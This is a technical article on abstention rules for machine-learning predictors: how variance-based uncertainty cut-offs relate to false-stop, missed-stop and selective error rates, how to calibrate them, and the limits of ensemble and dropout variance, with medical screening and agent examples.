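# Abstention thresholds on model uncertainty: why variance cut-offs guarantee no error rate and how to calibrate them

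## The abstention rule and its two kinds of error

Many systems add a check to an automated predictor that either releases its output or withholds it and hands the case to a person. Researchers call this abstention, selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. They study it mostly where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as in medical diagnosis, driving, and language models that make up facts.

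The usual version starts from a fixed predictor f, which turns an input x into an answer f(x). Next to it sits an uncertainty score U(x), a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. It might be the spread of predictions across several separately trained models (ensemble variance), or the spread across repeated passes of one network with random units switched off (dropout variance). A threshold t, or cut-off, turns the score into a decision:

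- if U(x) ≤ t, answer with f(x);
- if U(x) > t, abstain.

Only the order in which the score ranks cases matters here. If every score and the threshold are doubled, the system abstains on the same cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, build their method on this fact and assume nothing about the score except that it ranks cases. The score therefore need not be a probability, and a cut-off of, say, 0.1 has no meaning until someone checks which cases fall on either side of it.

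In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) set out the standard framework for classifiers that can abstain. They describe a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a selection function that accepts or rejects each input, and they study the trade-off between the share of inputs accepted and the error on those inputs. They trace the reject option to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers, which assume that the distribution of cases is fully known.

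Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands applied such a rule to breast screening, testing it retrospectively on an archive of 41,469 mammography exams, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Their network gives each exam a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score. If the uncertainty is low, the network alone determines whether to recall the woman for further tests. If it is high, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The network decided 38% of exams alone, with recall and cancer detection rates close to those of ordinary double reading.

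Two women had invasive cancers that the network alone would not have flagged, but the rule would have sent both exams to radiologists because their uncertainty scores were 0.86 and 0.98. A third woman, aged 52, had an early cancer and an uncertainty score of 0.57, which counted as certain, so she would have gone home undiagnosed. RSNA presents hers as the only cancer found at screening that the network would have missed under the combined strategy.

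The other setting is a software agent, a program that takes actions such as editing files or sending money. Here the "answer" is the next action, and abstaining means pausing to ask a person. In *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, the agent requests a human when its confidence in the next action falls below a preset threshold. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, need approval however high the confidence. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautioned that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

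Any threshold trades missed stops, which let a wrong answer or action through, against false stops, which hold up a right one. False stops are a problem even when a person is there to help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question per period. A question that an agent could have settled alone may delay another agent's question that needs a human.

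### Five rates from one table

Take 1,000 cases. The model would get 900 right and 100 wrong if it answered them all. With some threshold in place, the system does this:

| | Model would be right | Model would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers | 855 | 56 | 911 |
| System abstains | 45 | 44 | 89 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

"Wrong" covers every kind of mistake. In screening, a needless recall and an overlooked tumour both belong in the second column, so a missed stop is not necessarily a missed cancer.

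Filling in the bottom row of counts requires knowing what the model would have answered when it abstained. This is easy when the threshold is applied outside the model, because the withheld answer exists and can be compared with a label. When a language model itself replies "I don't know", the evaluator has to elicit the missing answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *I-CALM* by forcing a best guess after each abstention.

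Five rates follow from the table:

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-stop rate | Among cases the model would get right, the share on which the system abstains | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Missed-stop rate | Among cases the model gets wrong, the share on which the system does not abstain | 56 / 100 = 56% |
| Coverage | Among all cases, the share that the system answers | 911 / 1,000 = 91.1% |
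| Selective error | Among answered cases, the share that are wrong | 56 / 911 = 6.1% |
| Joint error | Among all cases, the share that are both answered and wrong | 56 / 1,000 = 5.6% |

Three of these fractions count the same 56 cases in the numerator and differ only in the denominator. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the selective error, while someone about to submit a case needs the joint error, because they don't yet know whether the system will answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction and calls the joint error "generalized risk". Joint error equals coverage times selective error, or equivalently the model's overall error rate times the missed-stop rate (10% × 56%).

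The names are easy to confuse, and "the error rate is about 6%" would be a fair summary of two of them. But a system can match the example on one or two rates and be nothing like it on the rest:

| System | False-stop | Missed-stop | Coverage | Selective error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 5% | 56% | 91.1% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Withholds 44% of answers at random | 44% | 56% | 56% | 10% | 5.6% |
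| Answers only 94 right and 6 wrong cases | 89.6% | 6% | 10% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Same two stop rates, but the model gets 300 of 1,000 wrong | 5% | 56% | 83.3% | 20.2% | 16.8% |

The random system (averages shown) has the same joint error and missed-stop rate as the example, although its stops carry no information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding a language model's answers at random lowers the share of questions that get a false answer "without improving a single decision". The very cautious system keeps the selective error near 6% by withholding nine in ten correct answers. In the last row, both stop rates are unchanged, but the selective error has more than tripled because the cases are harder. A limit on one rate therefore doesn't limit the others, and a buyer needs to know the denominator to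 interpret a claim of "at most 6% error".

This happens with real models too. Zong and colleagues compared two prompts for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions weighted towards obscure topics. The selective error was 22.0% with a plain instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, and 35.5% with their own, more elaborate prompt. But with the plain instruction, the model also withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 19% with the elaborate prompt. Which prompt is better depends on how much harm a false stop does.

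### Every threshold at once

Some of these differences come from the score and some from where the threshold is set. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that attempts only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower joint error (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives far more right answers (72% of all questions against 4.95%). Neither figure shows which model abstains better, because the second might do just as well as the first if it kept only its most confident 5% of answers.

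To separate the two, one can vary the threshold and record coverage and selective error at each setting. Suppose a lower cut-off in the running example makes the system abstain on 180 of the cases it would have got right and 70 of those it would have got wrong. The system then gives 720 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so coverage falls to 75% and selective error to 4%. If the cut-off is so high that the system never abstains, coverage is 100% and selective error is the model's error rate on all cases, 10%. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective error against coverage for every possible threshold. It has no value at zero coverage, because selective error is undefined when the system gives no answers.

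Lowering the cut-off never raises the joint error or the missed-stop rate, and never reduces the false-stop rate. Selective error, however, can rise or fall. If the system in the example withheld ten more answers, all of them correct, 56 of the remaining 901 would be wrong, and the selective error would rise from 6.1% to 6.2%. Methods that search for a safe threshold have to allow for this.

The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) has the false-stop rate on its horizontal axis. Its vertical axis is the share of wrong cases that the system stops, which is one minus the missed-stop rate. The two cut-offs above give the points (5%, 44%) and (20%, 70%), and random stopping gives the diagonal. Some papers, including *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), treat correct answers as the positive class instead, which reflects the curve but leaves the area under it unchanged.

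That area, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong case has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means the score ranks cases no better than chance, and 1 means every wrong case outranks every right one. Traub and colleagues point out that AUROC does not reflect how accurate the model is. A model that errs on 1% of cases can have the same AUROC as one that errs on 40%.

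The area under the risk-coverage curve reflects accuracy, but Traub and colleagues find that it puts too much weight on high-confidence errors. They propose plotting joint error against coverage instead, which substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

These pictures are useful for comparing scores, but they do not determine a threshold. A score's AUROC is the same whichever cut-off is used, even one at which the system never stops, so a user cannot tell from a reported AUROC of 0.9 alone how often the deployed system will stop needlessly or fail to stop.

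### From counted cases to future ones

To choose a threshold with known error rates, a designer needs a *calibration set*, a collection of labelled cases kept out of training. Training cases are unsuitable because a model usually makes fewer mistakes on them. Verboom's team set their thresholds on one half of the archive and evaluated the strategy on the other. They split the archive by patient. The 41,469 exams came from only 15,522 women, so splitting by exam would have put images of the same woman in both halves.

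Even then, another 1,000 cases from the same source would give somewhat different counts from those in the table. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the false-stop rate, estimated from 900 cases, has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, while the missed-stop rate, estimated from only 100, has a standard error of about 5 points. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so its missed-stop rate is harder to estimate precisely.

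Any claim about future cases also requires assuming that they resemble the calibration cases. The usual assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling calibration and future cases together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a single archive, even though they are not independent. Scans from a new machine generally do not satisfy it. If 99 calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them.

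Such data can support two kinds of guarantee, one stronger than the other. R is the true rate that the designer wants to limit, α is the target, and t̂ is the threshold computed from the calibration set. Because t̂ depends on which cases were sampled for that set, R(t̂) is random.

- A *high-probability guarantee* says that Pr[R(t̂) ≤ α] ≥ 1 − δ. In all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, the chosen threshold meets the target.
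- An *average guarantee* says that E[R(t̂)] ≤ α. The target holds on average over calibration sets and future cases, though a particular threshold may miss it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv aim for a high-probability guarantee on selective error. Conformal prediction methods typically give a guarantee that holds on average. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes them as returning a set of candidate answers that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, given exchangeable data.

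A cut-off rule whose false-stop rate averages 5% over possible calibration sets can exceed 5% with the one set a designer has. Suppose the designer has 99 calibration cases that the model gets right, wants a false-stop rate of at most 5%, and puts the cut-off at the 95th lowest of their scores. The next right case is equally likely to land in any of 100 places among those scores, and 5 of them are above the cut-off, so the average rate is exactly 5%. If the cases are independent draws, however, the true false-stop rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of possible calibration sets and exceeds 10% for about 2.5% of them. To keep the rate within 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets, the designer has to raise the cut-off to the 98th lowest score. This lowers the average false-stop rate to 2% but may let more wrong answers through.

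## What ensemble variance and dropout variance measure

Ensemble variance and dropout variance are popular scores because they need no labels at the time of use and work with almost any neural network. Both rely on the idea that if several models fit the training data about equally well but predict different things for a new input, the data do not determine the answer for that input. Researchers call this *epistemic* uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, as opposed to *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes, such as coin flips. Disagreement among models is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, and its size depends heavily on choices that have little to do with the data.

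### Computing the disagreement

To build an ensemble, an engineer trains M networks of the same design on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and processes the training examples in a different order. For a new input x, network m predicts a number μₘ(x). The ensemble's answer is the average of these predictions, μ̄(x), and the ensemble variance is

V(x) = [(μ₁(x) − μ̄(x))² + … + (μ_M(x) − μ̄(x))²] / (M − 1).

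Suppose five networks estimate the diameter of a tumour as 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 mm. Their mean is 20 mm and their squared deviations sum to 10, so the variance is 10/4 = 2.5 mm². Some authors divide by the number of networks instead, which gives 2 mm². In centimetres, the variance of 2.5 mm² becomes 0.025 cm². A cut-off of 0.1 would therefore make the system abstain if it works in millimetres and answer if it works in centimetres.

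Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed ensembles as a general way to estimate the uncertainty of neural networks, with five members as the default. Each network predicts a mean and a noise variance σₘ²(x), and the total uncertainty is the average noise variance plus V(x), the variance of the means. They describe using V(x) alone, from networks trained only to minimise squared error, as a common heuristic, and show on a small curve-fitting problem that it does worse than learning the noise too. For unfamiliar inputs, they measured the certainty of the averaged prediction instead of V(x). They found that networks trained on handwritten digits became less certain on images of letters as members were added to the ensemble.

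Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, and dropout can produce varied predictions with less. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The variance of the outputs from T passes over the same input then replaces V(x). For numerical predictions, they add a constant for noise in the data, which they tune on validation data. The constant is the same for every input, so it does not change how the score ranks cases.

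Gal and Ghahramani argued from theory that a network with dropout approximates a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. They suggested that a system, such as a post office machine that sorts letters by zip code, could pass uncertain inputs to a person. They also tested the method on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Beyond the end of the record, the spread of predictions kept growing in a network with ReLU units but stayed bounded in one with tanh units. They plotted eight standard deviations for the tanh network, rather than the two they used for the others, to make its spread visible.

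A classifier predicts a probability for each class, and the usual measure of disagreement for classifiers uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

D(x) = H(p̄(x)) − [H(p₁(x)) + … + H(p_M(x))] / M.

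This quantity is called *mutual information* or *BALD* (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). It is the average amount one would learn about the predicted class from being told which network made the prediction. Dropout passes can replace the networks. The table gives its value in nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms) for four networks that choose between classes A and B.

| Probability of A from each network | Variance | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement D |
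|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 0.27 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

### Errors that all members share

For numerical predictions, a line of algebra shows exactly what the variance captures. If y is the true value, then

average of (μₘ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + average of (μₘ − μ̄)².

The last term is the ensemble variance, with M in the denominator. It equals the amount by which the ensemble's squared error is lower than the average squared error of its members, and it can be computed without labels. But the system's answer is the average μ̄, so the error that matters for abstention is the one that remains after averaging. This is the first term on the right, and the variance does not contain it. In the example, the variance is the same whether the tumour is really 20 mm across, which makes the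 ensemble exactly right, or 30 mm across, which makes it 10 mm out.

A variance threshold therefore helps only to the extent that the networks' predictions differ more on inputs where their average is less accurate. They often do, but how reliably depends on the task.

This fails completely in two situations in the table above. When all four networks give each class 50%, the system can only guess, but the disagreement is zero, so it doesn't abstain. A threshold on the entropy of the averaged prediction would catch this case, because the entropy is at its maximum. When all four networks give class A 95% and the answer is B, the disagreement is again zero and the entropy is also low. No score computed only from the networks' outputs can distinguish this case from one where they give the same 95% and are right.

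Successful training can produce the 50/50 case. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which a hidden coin decides whether a label is 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the available data do not reveal the coin. Knowing the coin would remove 0.368 nats of uncertainty. In an ensemble that represented this faithfully, about half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1, giving D(x) = 0.368. But a network that trains on many instances of the problem gets the lowest loss by predicting 50% every time, so all members end up predicting 50%. In Young's ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The result assumes that a single best predictor exists and that training gets close to it. These assumptions fit networks that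 learn from many related tasks better than networks that fit one fixed dataset.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, apply a similar split to models that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Their measure of error is the log loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Some of it is irreducible, because text is partly unpredictable. They divide the rest into two parts:

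- the *visible* part is the average loss of the members minus the loss of their pooled prediction, and it is zero when all members agree;
- the *invisible* part is the loss of the pooled prediction minus the irreducible loss, and it includes every error that the members share.

Suppose an ensemble's members have an average loss of 2.3, their pooled prediction has a loss of 2.2, and the irreducible loss is 1.8. The members' avoidable loss is then 0.5, and their disagreement measures only 0.1 of it. The other 0.4 might arise because the models are too small to represent the right answer, in which case training more copies would not reveal it. The 0.4 is also hard to measure because the irreducible loss of natural text is an estimate.

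### Dropout variance and the amount of data

Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data should shrink as data accumulate, but dropout variance may not shrink, even for a single linear unit.

Let the unit have inputs xᵢ and weights wᵢ, so that its normal output is Σ wᵢxᵢ. In the form of dropout that Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, analyse, each input independently becomes zero with probability p and otherwise becomes xᵢ/(1 − p), which keeps its average at xᵢ. The variance follows in four steps:

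1. The output with dropout is f = Σ wᵢxᵢzᵢ/(1 − p), where zᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
2. The variance of zᵢ is p(1 − p).
3. Each term of the sum therefore has variance [wᵢxᵢ/(1 − p)]² · p(1 − p) = p/(1 − p) · wᵢ²xᵢ².
4. The zᵢ are independent, so the variances add up: Var(f) = p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

With weights 2 and −1 and inputs 1 and 3, the squared products of weight and input sum to 4 + 9 = 13. The variance is then 1.4 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 13 at a rate of 0.5. Doubling both inputs quadruples the variance.

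The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. It can affect the variance only through the weights, which normally settle at fixed values that are not all zero as the data grow, so the variance levels off above zero. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, the variance due to uncertain weights shrinks roughly as one over the number of examples. The formula also contains no measure of how close x is to the training inputs.

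Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism for networks of any design. They prove that repeating every training example any number of times leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged, because training minimises an average loss plus a fixed penalty on the weights, and copying the dataset changes neither. They concede that the example is somewhat contrived. In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, the penalty is supposed to weaken as the dataset grows, which changes the weights but still does not drive the variance to zero in the linear unit. Other researchers have proposed learning the dropout rate from the data. This does address the criticism, but Osband and colleagues note that it comes with no guarantee on how fast the result approaches the correct uncertainty.

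Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, tested the point experimentally. They trained a linear network with 500 weights to predict a constant from 3,200 noisy values that averaged 10. In theory, the dropout variance in this network depends on the dropout rate, the number of weights and the square of the value to be predicted, and on nothing else. Increasing the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 10 made only a modest difference, which they attribute to sampling, whereas raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled the variance:

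| Dropout rate | Variance in theory | Measured, noise of 1 | Measured, noise of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

Larger nonlinear networks behaved similarly, with one exception. When Verdoja and Kyrki gave the last layer a bias, a constant that dropout does not affect, and trained the network on noisy values around 0.5, its weights became zero and the bias became 0.5, so the dropout variance was zero for every input. They conclude that the dropout rate must be tuned before the variance can match the epistemic uncertainty. The strength of the weight penalty also matters, according to *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), which deals with signals from optical pulse sensors.

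Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) ran a more direct test in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted a curve to data with the middle of the range removed. Two Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process and a network with a probability distribution over its weights, gave much higher uncertainty inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout variance stayed nearly constant throughout, whether there were 15 training points or 150. Pooling dropout networks from several random starts did make the uncertainty rise in these regions, but that requires training an ensemble. These were small networks on artificial problems, and Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method.

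The linear formula suggests why Gal and Ghahramani saw the spread grow beyond the end of the carbon dioxide record. The output of a ReLU unit can keep growing as its input grows, and the variance grows with it, whether or not data are missing there. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the variance leveled off too. If this explanation is right, dropout variance does little to reveal a gap in the middle of the data, where the inputs are no larger than elsewhere.

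### Ensemble variance and the starting weights

Separately trained networks can reach qualitatively different solutions, whereas the common approximations to Bayesian networks tend to describe small variations around one solution. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives this as an explanation for why ensembles consistently do better on benchmarks. But how much separately trained networks differ depends partly on how random their initial weights were.

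Suppose each member of an ensemble is a linear model with two weights, trained on a single example with input (1, 0) and target 3. Training moves the first weight to 3 but never changes the second, because the second input is zero and the error does not depend on that weight. Each member therefore keeps its random initial second weight, w₂, and predicts 3 + 2w₂ for a new input (1, 2). If the initial weights have standard deviation α (not the target error rate here), the ensemble variance is 4α².

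Young proves the general version. It assumes a linear model with more weights than training examples, targets without noise, and gradient descent in very small steps that runs until the model fits the data exactly. The ensemble variance is then

V(x) = α²‖P_N x‖²,

where P_N x is the part of x that is perpendicular to every training input. In the example, that part is (0, 2), and its squared length is 4.

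The correct variance depends on how large the true weights are likely to be. If they come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, Bayes' rule gives a variance of τ²‖P_N x‖². The ensemble variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct value, and this factor can be any positive number. With τ = 1, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 make the variance 100 times too small, and a standard deviation of 10 makes it 100 times too large. The fit to the training data can't reveal the error, because it is perfect in both cases. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, while varying α by a factor of about 300. The typical deviation from the formula was 1.9%, and the ensemble variance matched the correct value only where α equaled τ.

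The factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so in this model the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as Bayes' rule does. The result undermines any cut-off chosen by its numerical value, but a cut-off set on labelled cases automatically accounts for the factor. The length of P_N x measures how much of the input lies in directions that the training data never covered. Deep networks do not meet Young's assumptions, so the result does not guarantee that their ranking matches that of Bayes' rule. Young places practical ensembles somewhere between this model and the hidden-coin problem, in which all members converge on the same prediction.

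Osband and colleagues show how to correct the scale, at least for linear models with normally distributed noise. They add fresh noise to each member's targets and include in each member's prediction its own random function, which stays fixed during training. The members are then exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of models that remain plausible given the data. But the designer has to supply the noise level and the distribution of the random functions, and choosing that distribution amounts to choosing τ.

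### Noise from a small number of members

Even when its scale is right, a variance computed from five networks is a noisy estimate. If the M predictions for an input are independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimated variance has a relative standard deviation of √(2/(M − 1)), or about 71% for five members. With five members, the estimate falls below half the true variance about 26% of the time and above twice the true variance about 9% of the time.

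This noise can also rank inputs in the wrong order. If one input has twice the true variance of another and the two estimates are independent, five members misorder them about 26% of the time. Reducing the relative standard deviation of the estimate to 10% would take 201 networks. An extra dropout pass takes much less computation than an extra network. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for most of their plots, which would reduce the relative standard deviation to about 4.5% if the outputs were roughly normal. They also considered 10 passes reasonable, which would leave it at 47%.

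A fixed ensemble gives the same input the same score every time, so engineers can use labelled cases to measure how well that particular set of networks works, including the effect of its sampling noise. Dropout draws new random masks on every call unless the engineer fixes them in advance. If they aren't fixed, the model may answer an input near the cut-off on one call and abstain on the next.

### Disagreement in larger models

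Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how the part of the loss visible as disagreement between models changes with model size, using 72 comparisons between public language models and 35 settings of their own character-level models. This part falls in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the model family. A model ten times larger shows roughly 17% to 37% less disagreement, so a cut-off set on the smaller model would probably trigger abstention too rarely.

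Ensembles can remain useful as models grow, even though their members disagree less, because the invisible part of the loss falls faster than the visible part. In the Pythia family of language models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by 37% and the invisible part by 48%, so disagreement reveals a growing share of their total. How fast that share grows depends on the estimate of the irreducible loss, and for some estimates the growth is slight. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, as a measure of unfamiliarity should be.

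Methods that build an ensemble with less compute reduce the disagreement further. One method is to train a single model partway, then continue with several copies that process the remaining data in different orders. According to the curve that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, splitting halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement between fully independent runs. Another method, LoRA, trains only small add-on matrices on top of a shared model. In their experiments, it gave two to four times less disagreement than continuing to train all the weights from the same point. Rewarding the members for being different increased disagreement, but mostly because the individual models got worse.

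Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible reason for the decline. Averages over groups of trained networks differ less from one another than the individual networks do, and these differences vanish as the groups grow. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image classifiers. He suggests that a wide network may work like such a group, since each of its layers combines the outputs of many units. On handwritten digits, ensembles of ten wide networks disagreed less than ensembles of ten narrow ones, with similar accuracy, although Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible. The lower disagreement did not always harm the ranking. Wider networks separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better than narrow ones, while grouping the image classifiers made them slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

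Low disagreement also has causes other than size. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested five-member ensembles of ordinary graph neural networks on eight datasets and found very little disagreement. These networks make predictions about linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or the junctions in a road network. Compared with a single network, an ensemble raised the probability of the correct labels by less than 1% in classification and usually by about 5% in regression, whereas gains on well-known computer vision benchmarks are around 20%. Most of the gain in regression came from the more accurate average, and adding the variance of the members' means contributed little.

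The networks can agree closely even when much is still uncertain, as they did on a dataset of road traffic speeds. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at locations where it had training data. A Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rose away from those locations, gave far better probabilistic predictions, and so did a single fixed normal distribution that ignored location.

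The members of these ensembles had different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged those weights into a single network, it generally performed worse than an individual member, which suggests that the members had learned different ways of making nearly the same predictions. They attribute the agreement between members to the design of graph networks, which mix information between neighbouring nodes and so tend to give neighbours similar predictions. They prove that if all members fit the labelled nodes and their predictions vary little between neighbours, the members cannot differ much at the remaining nodes, except at those poorly connected to the labelled ones. The proof makes no assumption about the true values at the unlabelled nodes, so the members can agree closely there and all be wrong.

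## How well variance separates right answers from wrong ones

Setting a cut-off on labelled cases can correct for a score with the wrong scale, but not for one that puts cases in the wrong order. If wrong answers often get lower uncertainty scores than right ones, every cut-off either stops many good answers or lets many bad ones through. An alternative to variance is one minus the *top probability*, which is the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts. This score takes little compute because it needs only one pass through a single network. Many papers call the top probability the softmax response, after the softmax function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities.

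Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the top probability with dropout variance in 2017. They measured the variance of the output for the predicted class, with dropout left on only in the network's last fully connected layer. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, both scores gave nearly the same selective error at every coverage. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the top probability was much better. At 60% coverage, its selective error was 10%, compared with more than 20% for dropout variance. Geifman and El-Yaniv used only the top probability in their remaining experiments. They compared the scores on one network design with dropout in one layer, so the results may not carry over to ensembles.

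### Disagreement and total uncertainty

Newer comparisons are harder to interpret because researchers use "variance" and "uncertainty" for different quantities. Suppose each network m in an ensemble gives class A a probability pₘ and class B the rest, and the average for A is p̄. If the label counts as 1 for A and 0 for B, its variance under the averaged prediction has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + average of (pₘ − p̄)².

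The left-hand side is the total variance. On the right, the first term is the noise that the networks predict, and the second is the ensemble variance, which measures their disagreement. In the earlier example where every network gives 50%, the ensemble variance is zero, but the total variance is at its maximum of 0.25.

With two classes, the total variance, the entropy of the averaged prediction and one minus its top probability all rise as p̄ approaches 50%, so they rank cases in the same order. With more classes their rankings can differ, but all three still measure total uncertainty. Ranking cases by disagreement can give a very different order.

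Methods that share a name can use different kinds of score. With dropout, Geifman and El-Yaniv used the disagreement between passes as the score, whereas Rabanser averaged the probabilities from the passes and used the highest average, which reflects total uncertainty.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on the same ensemble. The five networks in the ensemble were trained to tell benign from malignant nodules and tested on 5,000 images, in five rounds of 1,000 held-out images each. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better.

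| Score | What it measures | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Disagreement | 0.045 |
| Variance across networks | Disagreement | 0.036 |
| Top probability, averaged over five networks | Total uncertainty | 0.031 |
| Top probability, single network | Total uncertainty | 0.032 |

Both disagreement scores did worse than the top probability of a single network, which needs a fifth of the computation.

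Mutual information may have come last because it exaggerates small differences between confident predictions. When the networks differ only slightly, their mutual information is approximately their variance divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is small when p̄ is near 0 or 1. For example, if two networks give 48% and 52% for one image, and 97% and 99% for another, the first image has four times the variance of the second but less than a third of its mutual information (0.0008 against 0.0027 nats). A threshold on mutual information would therefore stop the second image before the first, although the networks are close to guessing on the first.

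The ranking did not hold for every practical outcome. Sadib and colleagues also tested a triage rule that sends a case to a radiologist if its uncertainty is high or its probability of malignancy is intermediate. The rule sent the fewest images to radiologists when it used variance (30.0%, against 31.1% with mutual information and 32.3% with the top probability). It wrongly advised against a biopsy for the fewest malignant nodules when it used the top probability (0.14%, against 0.22% with variance and 0.39% with mutual information).

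Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, use a score they call total predictive variance. For each image, they fit a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of class probabilities, to the predictions of 50 networks, then add up the variances of the class probabilities. Because they fit the distribution to the spread of the predictions, this sum is roughly the ensemble variance added up over classes. The score therefore measures disagreement among the networks, and "total" refers only to the sum over classes.

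They tested the score on 1,002 images of skin lesions, with a cut-off intended to give a selective error of 10%. For comparison, they used two evidential networks, each a single network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution directly. The two stop rates below follow from their published counts.

| Model | Error on all images | Coverage | Selective error | False-stop rate | Missed-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
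| Ensemble of 50 | 20% | 70% | 10.1% | 21% | 35% |
| Evidential, digamma loss | 24% | 63% | 8.7% | 24% | 23% |
| Evidential, exponential | 25% | 56% | 8.6% | 32% | 19% |

The ensemble answered the most images, but it also made the fewest errors before any abstention. The digamma network stopped far more of its own errors, at a slightly higher false-stop rate. The ensemble's higher coverage may therefore come from better predictions rather than from a better ordering of those predictions by uncertainty. The comparison omits the ensemble's top probability, so it does not show whether variance was the best score available.

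### What averaging adds

Ensembles often improve selective prediction, mainly because averaging changes the top probability. *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (Ding, Cao and Luo, 2023) found that ensembles had lower risk-coverage curves than their individual members on three image and three text datasets. The confidence score was the top probability of the averaged prediction.

To find the source of the gain, they sorted the test cases by how much the ensemble's members disagreed. Using the ensemble only for the half with the most disagreement, and a single network for the rest, gave almost the same curve as using the ensemble throughout. Using the ensemble only for the other half gave almost the same curve as using a single network throughout.

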